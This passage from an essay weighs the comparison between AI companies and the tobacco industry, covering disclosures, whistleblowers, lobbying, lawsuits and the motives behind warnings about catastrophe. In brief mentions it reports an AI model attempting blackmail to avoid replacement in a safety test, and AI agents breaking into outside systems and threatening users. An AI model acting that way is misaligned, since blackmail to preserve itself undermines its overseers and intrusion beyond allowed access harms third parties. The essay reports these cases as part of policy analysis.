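The tobacco comparison is the weaker part of their argument, because people also ask for better evidence when the evidence really is poor. They invite readers to guess which of three quotations came from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, a sceptic of climate action in 1990 and members of Congress opposing SB 1047 in 2024. All three ask for better evidence and are hard to tell apart. But in 1965 scientists had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, while in 2024 no AI system had caused mass casualties.

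Casper and colleagues specifically criticize *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, for not disclosing that five of the 17 had links to companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. Bommasani and colleagues later added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies. Tobacco companies also cited scientists without revealing who had paid them. In this case, however, anyone could look up the researchers' jobs, and nobody has shown that a company asked for the article.

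The article is also more moderate than the comparison suggests. It demands a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies, and it supports incident reporting and outside testing. Casper and colleagues object that it gives regulators no clear role in either. Some of its signatories addressed that objection through their work for a group that Newsom appointed after the veto to advise him on AI. Fei-Fei Li, one of the five researchers with undisclosed ties, helped lead the group, and Bommasani was a lead writer of its June 2025 report. The report treated forecasts and experiments as evidence, alongside harms that had already happened. It used the tobacco industry as a warning about what companies can hide, and recommended public disclosure, outside assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

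The two sides therefore agree on much of what governments should do first, but they still disagree about the drawbacks. Casper and colleagues call the burden of extra paperwork practically negligible compared with the risks. Opponents fear that reporting rules will lead to bans. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if lawmakers concluded from the reports that bans were necessary. The arguments of Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to ignore p(doom), apply mainly to bans, since a state can require a company to report accidents without knowing the probability of extinction.

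### Shaping and withholding findings

In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had added an extra review for research on sensitive topics, which required its scientists to consult the company's legal, policy and public relations teams before publishing. A senior manager told the researchers behind one paper about content recommendation technology to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not hide from the real challenges. Abdalla and Abdalla present the comment about tone as an instruction to Google's scientists in general, but Reuters described it as a comment on a single paper. The review process is better evidence of pressure than the comment because it covered many papers.

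The same month, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru left Google after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Managers had asked her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She says Google fired her, but Google said it had accepted her resignation. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite the case as an example of companies punishing employees who raise concerns. The paper appeared a few months later and became one of the best-known criticisms of the technology.

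The most detailed allegations of suppressed research concern Meta's other products. Four current or former employees gave the US Congress documents that they said showed Meta hiding research on the safety of children using its apps and virtual reality headsets. They also said that company lawyers had advised researchers against collecting sensitive data about children, which could have created legal trouble. Meta replied that any deletions were meant to protect minors' privacy. The documents do not concern AI catastrophe, but the public has to rely on what Meta and other AI companies say about that risk.

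AI developers have also kept quiet about failures. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Casper and colleagues complain that the company never published an account of what went wrong. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, and according to Nolan, the company reportedly knew about the incident for months. It disclosed the incident only after independent researchers revealed it, and conceded that it needed clearer standards for disclosing such incidents.

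But AI companies also publish results that make their own products look dangerous, which cigarette makers did not. Philip Morris, for example, did not publish Helmut Wakeham's list of carcinogens in 1961. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that, in a test with a fictional scenario where engineers planned to replace its model Claude Opus 4, the model tried to blackmail one of them in 84% of runs. Google DeepMind published a paper the same year on harms from advanced AI that could "permanently destroy humanity". OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and by early October it had alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaviour by its agents.

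These disclosures are good evidence against a tobacco-style conspiracy to deny that any danger exists. They are weaker evidence that the companies tell the public everything, because a company can disclose some findings and withhold others. Exxon let its scientists publish research on global warming even as its executives exaggerated the uncertainty. Some failures would also have become public anyway, since a company hacked by someone else's AI agents may detect the attack.

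AI companies' internal records may also reveal less than the tobacco archive did. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice to companies not to write down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could show the documents to a jury. An engineer who follows this advice reports a fault by talking to a manager instead of sending an email. This is why most of the 15 rules that Casper and colleagues propose would require companies to keep records.

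### Pressure on insiders and critics

Tobacco companies went to court to try to recover documents that a paralegal had leaked, while OpenAI used contracts to restrict what departing employees could say. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

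Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to employees' shares. Piper then published company documents with Altman's signature that contained similar terms. He may have signed them without reading them closely, so the signature does not prove that he knew. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the agreements.

While such agreements are in force, outsiders can learn little from former employees' silence. Suppose that without the agreements, former employees of 60% of dangerous companies and 5% of safe ones would speak out. Silence would then be 2.4 times as likely at a safe company as at a dangerous one. If the agreements cut those figures to 10% and 1%, silence would be only 1.1 times as likely. Such an agreement can hide a problem even if the company never enforces it, because employees only have to believe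 that it might.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about why, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

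Both accounts are hard to check because OpenAI has not said exactly what the researchers shared. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's computing infrastructure, which a company could have good security reasons to protect. But an employer that wanted to stop researchers from talking to investigators could give the same explanation. The three researchers said they feared that the company's handling of the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

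The law probably did not protect the dismissed employees. Charlie Bullock, a policy expert quoted by Nolan, said that California protects employees who report wrongdoing to the government or inside their company, but not those who take information to a private group or the press. He doubted that the law should protect the latter, but withheld judgement on whether the dismissals were right.

OpenAI has also put pressure on outside critics. In 2025 it sent subpoenas to several nonprofits during its legal fight with Elon Musk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had campaigned for AI regulation in California, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about a state bill. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was behind the groups that opposed it. That could explain questions about Encode's funding, but it is a poor reason to ask for messages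 about legislation.

AI companies have not been very successful at silencing insiders, if they are trying to. Evan Hubinger still worked at Anthropic when he wrote that AI could kill everyone. No senior scientist at a tobacco company could have written in 1961 that cigarettes might kill millions of people and expected to keep the job. Jacob Coxon, who resigned before accusing the companies of gambling with people's lives, was due to testify before the New York City Council at its speaker's request, alongside representatives of AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

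### Lobbying and elections

California's SB 1047 would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model to adopt a safety plan, and let the state's attorney general sue them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and, after lawmakers made many of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including many whose employers opposed it.

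A company can oppose a bill without denying the risk it addresses. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency to license the most powerful models. The next year, OpenAI argued in its letter against SB 1047 that the federal government should handle such risks. A company might sincerely prefer one national law to fifty state laws, but it could also prefer a national law because Congress was unlikely to pass one. Newsom gave a further reason for his veto, unrelated to a lack of proof. He thought a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

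Investors and executives have since spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that favours a single, light set of national AI rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, much of it from Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on AI safety and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Tobacco companies lobbied for a shared position through the Tobacco Institute, whereas money from the AI industry has gone to both sides of the debate over regulation.

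Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the campaign group Public Citizen accused AI companies of hypocrisy for warning about cyberattacks after they had blocked regulation. The charge fits companies that did both, but it overlooks differences between companies.

Anthropic warns that AI could cause a catastrophe, but it has also sought rules that some safety advocates consider too weak. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would have let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that a catastrophe was imminent. It would also have overridden some state laws, and it would not have required model evaluators to be licensed. Critics called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.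 Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws because it was not precise enough.

### Laws and lawsuits

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025, with Anthropic's support. It applies to *frontier developers*, companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state.

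The law also prohibits a frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption therefore does not cover an executive who sincerely believes something that no careful person would, whereas in the tobacco case the government had to prove intent.

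Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's penalties, which apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum is $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for companies worth hundreds of billions. The law does not restrict what investors such as Marc Andreessen say about the risk. It protects employees who work on safety if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not if they report it to an outside group such as METR.

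The US Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive statements, and does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. By the end of September 2026 it had begun investigating safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Discovery in lawsuits could bring out more documents. In June 2026 Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). The state's complaint alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and suicides. More than 20 other suits against the company were pending around then. These cases concern harm to individual users, but tobacco companies also faced suits over individual smokers long before the states obtained the companies' files.

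A broader case followed on 12 November 2026, when Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and alleges five unlawful practices, including developing superintelligence and AI that improves itself. As of the next day, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

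The nonprofits accuse the AI companies of going ahead despite dangers they admit, whereas the government accused the tobacco companies of denying what they knew. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) calls the defendants "frank" about the danger and says that "Defendants are not wrong." It quotes Dario Amodei's 25% estimate and a warning about insurance from Anthropic's prospectus. It also quotes Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world and great companies, without noting that he may have been joking.

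Cooperation on safety carries a legal risk. In September 2026 an antitrust suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming their paying subscribers, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The cigarette companies agreed in 1953 not to compete over whose product was safer, whereas the AI companies are accused of agreeing to slow down, which could make their products safer. If the suit succeeds, executives will have a new reason to keep quiet about risks, because their warnings will have helped the plaintiffs in court.

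## Who gains from warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe?

Cigarette companies spent decades denying that their product was deadly, but several AI companies volunteer that theirs might kill everyone. The tobacco comparison does not predict this. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) calls it radically new and notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the danger from its reactors. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making. Critics of AI companies have offered three explanations for the warnings: they advertise the product's power, distract from harm that AI is already doing, or help large companies shape regulation in their favour.

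### Advertising, distraction and regulatory capture

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of catastrophe can serve as advertising, because a technology that could wipe out civilisation sounds able to handle some work emails. He says AI is so expensive that it will pay off only if people use it in nearly everything they do, and that they will do so only if they think it is extraordinarily powerful. He does not accuse anyone of lying, but thinks a sincere warning can still help to sell the product, whether or not the speaker intends it to.

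The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* makes a similar case about investors. In January 2026 Dario Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the dangers of AI, and 17 days later Anthropic raised $30 billion. The magazine calls the essay a pitch deck. Calling a technology the most consequential in history warns the public but also excites investors, and calling Anthropic the responsible developer gives them a reason to prefer it to its rivals.

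The timing is weak evidence. If a company raises money four times a year, about one essay in five will appear by chance in the 17 days before a funding round. Amodei's hopeful essay of October 2024 also came out the month before Amazon put another $4 billion into Anthropic.

Companies also publish frightening test results in system cards, documents that describe a model's training and failures. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that these look like safety labels required by law, although companies volunteer them. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 gave an alarming account of the model's behaviour but omitted the testers' prompts and interventions. This made the model look more capable than it was, which fits the advertising explanation. Companies have less choice now, because California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a report with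 each new model.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are the best-known proponents of the distraction explanation. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they list harms AI already causes, including wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by management software. They argue that companies use pseudoscientific reports to direct regulators' attention to imaginary dangers instead. Lennard (2026) adds data centres and AI weapons to the list in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*.

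Kayser-Bril suggests that the distraction began in early 2023, when European lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act, which dealt mainly with documented problems such as discrimination. That March, Elon Musk and others signed a call for a pause in training the most powerful models, but none of the executives who signed paused their own work. By September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the warning about extinction and praising voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives secretly agreed on this. He thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it.

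His chronology leaves out some facts that don't fit his argument. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the March letter. The EU's 2024 AI Act also gave developers of the most powerful general-purpose models duties that were not in the Commission's 2021 draft, including a duty to assess "systemic" risks. If the companies hoped that talk of catastrophe would spare them regulation, it did not do so in Europe.

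Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of the claim that warnings of an AI catastrophe distract from present harms, in three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about a catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Lawmakers may react differently, since they have time for only a limited number of bills.

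The most common charge is regulatory capture. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru, the AI ethics researcher who left Google in 2020, says that Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei market their systems as superintelligent while lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation", so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, also sees more immediate danger in letting AI developers decide how to govern themselves. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that fear of superintelligence is making the industry more secretive and more concentrated.

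These critics mean different things by capture. Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of wanting rules so strict that open-source developers could not survive, while Gebru accuses the companies of wanting rules too weak to restrain them. The evidence so far fits Gebru's version better. The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have overridden some state laws, and for that reason Mowshowitz (2026), who often praises the company, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. California's laws put their heaviest duties on the largest developers, so a company that wanted to drive out small rivals would have little reason to support them.

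### DuPont and Philip Morris

Companies have profited from regulation of their own dangerous products before. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were damaging the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster* quotes a full-page advertisement that DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, ran the next year: "Before a valuable industry is hypothesized out of existence, more facts are needed."

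*Du Pont*, a hostile case study by the campaign group Greenpeace, says the company suspended its search for alternatives after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, because it no longer expected political pressure. In 1987 DuPont told Congress there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". It may have objected mainly to the regulation being unilateral, since an American law would have hurt DuPont and spared its foreign competitors, while a treaty would bind them all. DuPont had begun to support international limits in 1986.

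In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) explain why a treaty on CFCs suited DuPont. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and DuPont had promising substitutes. If governments restricted CFCs, customers would have to buy more expensive replacements that only a few companies could make. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that DuPont's pursuit of its own interests helped shape the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, as did the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation.

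DuPont's last change of position is harder to attribute to money alone. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told US senators that the evidence did not yet call for dramatic cuts. Eleven days later a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone had already thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Later that month DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026) credits this decision with speeding up the whole industry's transformation. By then both the company's financial interests and the science favoured a phase-out, so it is impossible to tell from the decision alone which one persuaded DuPont.

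Philip Morris had a commercial motive when it campaigned for years for the law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco in June 2009. The company sold about half the cigarettes in the United States, and the law restricted the advertising and new products that smaller companies needed to win its customers. Rivals opposed the law and nicknamed it the Marlboro Monopoly Act. Major anti-smoking groups supported it because they expected it to save lives.

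Both cases show that a company can gain from regulation of a real hazard it created. DuPont stood to gain from the 1987 ozone treaty, but dismissing the treaty for that reason would have been a mistake, because CFCs were depleting the ozone layer.

The precedents also differ from AI in ways that weaken the comparison. DuPont and Philip Morris supported regulation only after other people had established the danger over their objections, and neither company described its product as deadly to impress customers. So the two cases support the capture explanation but offer little evidence about the advertising and distraction explanations. DuPont also had a safer chemical to sell in place of CFCs. The nearest equivalent is Anthropic's claim to build safer AI than its competitors, but Anthropic says its own AI could still cause a catastrophe.

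### Alexander's three arguments

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) calls all the critics' explanations "clearly false". Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, has worried about AI for many years. He also helped former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo write a widely read 2025 scenario that could end in human extinction, so he has a reputation at stake.

Alexander begins by saying that experts who do not work for big AI companies are just as worried as those who do. In the 2024 edition of Katja Grace's survey, more than half of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, now spend much of their time warning about AI. LeCun, who is not worried, runs an AI company that Alexander says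 is worth $3 billion.

This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear. It is weaker evidence about why executives repeat it, because a company can exploit a fear that other people sincerely hold. The executives who talk most about catastrophe are also more worried than the typical outsider. Amodei's 25% is five times the median in Grace's 2023 survey, though his figure covers more than extinction. Some experts without ties to AI companies reject the fear altogether. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, call fear of an AI apocalypse "the narrative of Big Tech" and repeat Bender and Hanna's judgement that the evidence for it is thin or even nonexistent. They have a small stake of their own, since their reading list for anxious readers begins with Bender and Hanna's book.

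Alexander also argues that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. The record supports him, especially on Amodei. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with the risk from superintelligence. A 62-page record of it survives. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which developers would neglect safety, and hoped they could cooperate instead. He also hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how to raise more money and win.

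When Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, he was returning to an idea he had held for at least nine years. He is therefore unlikely to have adopted his fears to raise money for Anthropic.

But believing early on that AI is dangerous doesn't explain why someone emphasizes the danger now, because people choose when to voice an opinion, how strongly, and to whom. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts Altman's 2015 blog post about the threat to humanity's existence with his testimony to the US Senate in May 2023. He listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and economic effects for the senators, and said only that the technology could go "quite wrong". Two weeks later he signed the statement on extinction. His beliefs are unlikely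 to have changed that quickly, so he was probably adjusting what he said to his audience.

Investors could also turn sincere beliefs into a sales message through the kind of selection that Holman and Bruner described. If predictions of catastrophe attract capital, investors will favour founders who already make them. The industry would then sound more alarmed than it would have without the money, even though each founder had sincerely said the same thing for years.

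Finally, Alexander argues that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". Later events give him some support. The nonprofits that sued in November to stop AI development quoted Amodei's estimate in their complaint, and Serazio, who thinks the warnings help to sell AI, concedes that the public deeply dislikes the technology. Other industries avoid such publicity. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport, a computer scientist, imagines Ford publishing a slick report that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames. He wants to show how absurd the AI companies' behaviour is, but his example also shows why the warnings would be strange advertising.

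Nvidia sells chips to most of the AI industry, so anything that increased demand for AI would help it at least as much as it helped Anthropic. If talk of extinction increased demand, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, should welcome it, but he calls it hurtful.

Still, this is the weakest of Alexander's arguments, because a company has more than one audience. The same essay can frighten voters, excite investors and attract talented researchers who want to work somewhere that takes safety seriously. The harm that warnings do to a company is evidence against a carefully planned conspiracy, but a company could drift into the habit of issuing them because they brought in money and recruits at first, and face the lawsuits only later.

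### Why a worried company might keep building

Newport thinks the companies are in the wrong whether or not they believe their own warnings. He argues that if they do, they should stop building AI at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a third possibility. SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") is the position that worried companies should halt and worried employees should resign. Alexander would prefer a global pause but wants a backup plan in case governments never agree to one. Under this plan, companies that care about safety stay ahead of those that do not. When they are close to superintelligence, they stop and use their lead, perhaps two months or six, to study safety with the help of very advanced models. They wait to release a superintelligence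 until just before a careless rival would.

Replying to Alexander in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that this plan amounts to openly nationalist calls to win the AI race. In both cases, people who see themselves as the good side conclude that they must build dangerous AI as fast as they can, before the bad side does. Buterin has only medium confidence in his argument, but it identifies a real difficulty in judging a company from outside. Until the moment it is supposed to stop, a safety-minded company behaves exactly like one that wants only to win. A sincere warning can therefore justify what the company would have done for profit anyway.

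### What the warnings have cost

Actions that put the speaker's own interests at risk are better evidence of belief than essays. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares, by Alexander's figure, when he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement in 2024. OpenAI later dropped the threat to his shares, so he may have lost nothing, but he did not know that when he refused. Someone who thinks, as he does, that AI has about an 80% chance of killing everyone has less use for savings than someone who expects a long retirement. The refusal is therefore good evidence of what he believed, though it cannot show that he was right.

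Jacob Coxon's case is less clear. He became famous within days of resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, but Alexander says he probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, dismisses him as a 27-year-old who had been there "all of four months". Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects Coxon's prediction but defends his credentials, because he had already worked on a technical team at OpenAI for more than two years. Technology companies usually hand over shares gradually, so after a few months at Anthropic he would mostly have been giving up shares that he still had to earn by staying. That is a real sacrifice, but a smaller one than giving up wealth he already had.

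Neither resignation fits the advertising explanation well, since both men accused their former employers of recklessness. But most people who work at AI companies have not given up the kind of money that can be made there. The New Republic reports that when OpenAI let current and former employees sell shares, more than 600 of them sold $6.6 billion worth, an average of roughly $11 million each.

The companies had sacrificed little by the autumn of 2026. When Amodei called for a slowdown that September, *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) described his proposals as "relatively toothless" and found no substantive sign that Anthropic was restraining its own development.

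Some of the sharpest criticism has come from people who share Amodei's fears. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement on extinction Amodei had signed, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Steven Pinker, whom Seth Baum had once used as an example of a sceptic. They evidently disagree about the size of the risk, but their statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that campaigners and AI companies are working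 together on publicity.

Twelve days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

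Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and its competitors have not agreed to wait.

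The forecast measures how much the delay helps the world, not how much Anthropic loses by it. A company could sacrifice a great deal and achieve almost nothing if its rivals carried on. An outsider would need to know the size of Anthropic's sacrifice to judge whether Amodei means what he says, and that size is uncertain. Anthropic may lose customers to OpenAI or Google by releasing a model late, but in the meantime it can use some of its training computers to serve paying customers. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and looking responsible was valuable after more than 1,000 people had called it unsafe. The delay is better evidence of sincerity than another essay would have been, but much weaker evidence than Kokotajlo's refusal to sign.

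### Grants, careers and status

Researchers and campaigners outside the companies have interests too. Johnston (2026) acknowledges in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that many well-funded groups are trying to draw public attention to the risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. Johnston, who runs a watchdog group that criticises AI companies, also argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the attacks on these campaigners, so there is money on both sides.

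A group that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe would lose its purpose, and its employees would lose their jobs, if its donors decided that the danger was negligible. A young researcher who came to that conclusion would probably find it harder to get grants from donors who disagreed. Scientists with industry funding face the same pressures, but here they push estimates of the risk up instead of down.

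LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* makes this criticism of Yudkowsky's research institute, calling it "depressingly well-funded" and pointing to early support from the billionaire Peter Thiel. But Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 to build superhuman AI as soon as possible, and decided only later that this was dangerous. The institute's growing pessimism drove away Thiel, a major donor who liked ambitious technology, although it has since found other donors who share its fears.

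Grants are also small compared with what AI companies pay. A researcher who is good enough to study the safety of advanced AI can often get a job at a company that builds it, where an employee's shares may be worth millions. A researcher with that option accepts less money by taking a grant to warn about AI. The financial incentive to exaggerate is stronger for fundraisers, managers and writers, who have fewer chances to work for AI companies.

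People who warn of a danger can gain or lose status. According to EDF, an environmental group, a trade magazine accused Rowland and Molina of being Soviet agents after they correctly warned about CFCs, and for a decade no university chemistry department invited Rowland to lecture. The two shared a Nobel Prize in 1995. People who warn about AI today have an easier time. They can find admirers online, publishers for their books and senators willing to listen, although academics who make dramatic predictions may still lose their colleagues' respect.

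Selection probably matters more than any of these rewards. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the insiders who predict disaster are sincere but thinks other people need not believe them. He points out that nearly everyone in the AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalist community, which grew partly around Yudkowsky's writing. The people who joined were those who found the arguments for catastrophe convincing, so a survey of members would produce high estimates of the risk whether the arguments were good or bad.

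Karpf's point makes the number of worried researchers less persuasive. If 200 researchers became worried after reading the same few arguments, their agreement is much weaker evidence than 200 independent investigations would be. But this kind of selection also occurs among people who study earthquakes or epidemics, and among the companies' own staff, and it does not show that the worried researchers' arguments are wrong.

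The people who issue warnings may not be the ones who benefit. Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that the campaign against AI has mainly made AI developers more powerful, because governments came to believe exaggerated claims about what the technology could do. On this view, a campaigner who takes no money from the industry and wants to shut it down can still help it raise capital. Marcus himself has sold books and newsletters arguing that AI companies exaggerate what their models can do, a thesis that some of AI's recent achievements make harder to defend.

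### Safety funders who own AI shares

Some of the money for AI safety comes from people with a stake in AI companies, which can discourage warnings. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round, is also one of the main donors to research on existential risk. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation has been among the largest funders of AI safety work, invested in the same round. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that he and Anthropic's other founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If part of that goes to AI safety, the budgets of groups that criticise Anthropic may come to depend on its share price.

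Researchers who move between companies and nonprofits often keep their shares. This gives them a reason to hope that AI companies prosper, even if their current job is to warn about what those companies are building.

Such a stake could influence which remedies people recommend, even if it doesn't lower their estimate of the risk. Amodei's estimate remained high as his fortune grew. Someone with a p(doom) of 25% can conclude that the world should stop building advanced AI, or that the leading companies should continue, with more spending on safety research and mandatory outside testing. The New Republic finds Amodei's proposals reasonable but too modest for someone who thinks AI could destabilise civilisation within a year or two. People who own shares in AI companies have a reason to prefer remedies that keep those companies in business. So do many researchers who own none, because they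 enjoy working with the most advanced models and a ban would end their research.

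## How should a risk estimate be adjusted for the interests of whoever gives it?

A listener who discounts only one side's claims about AI will end up with a biased estimate. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, lets the listener treat both sides alike. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) applies the theorem to what people say. The listener multiplies the prior odds that a hazard is real by the likelihood ratio of the speaker's statement, which is the probability that the speaker would make it if the hazard were real divided by the probability that the speaker would make it if the hazard were not.

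### A developer and an advocate

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new product is dangerous, and then its developer says it is safe. The listener expects developers to say this about 95% of safe products and 80% of dangerous ones. The 80% includes developers who lie, misjudge their product or never looked for harm, and the proportions of each don't affect the calculation.

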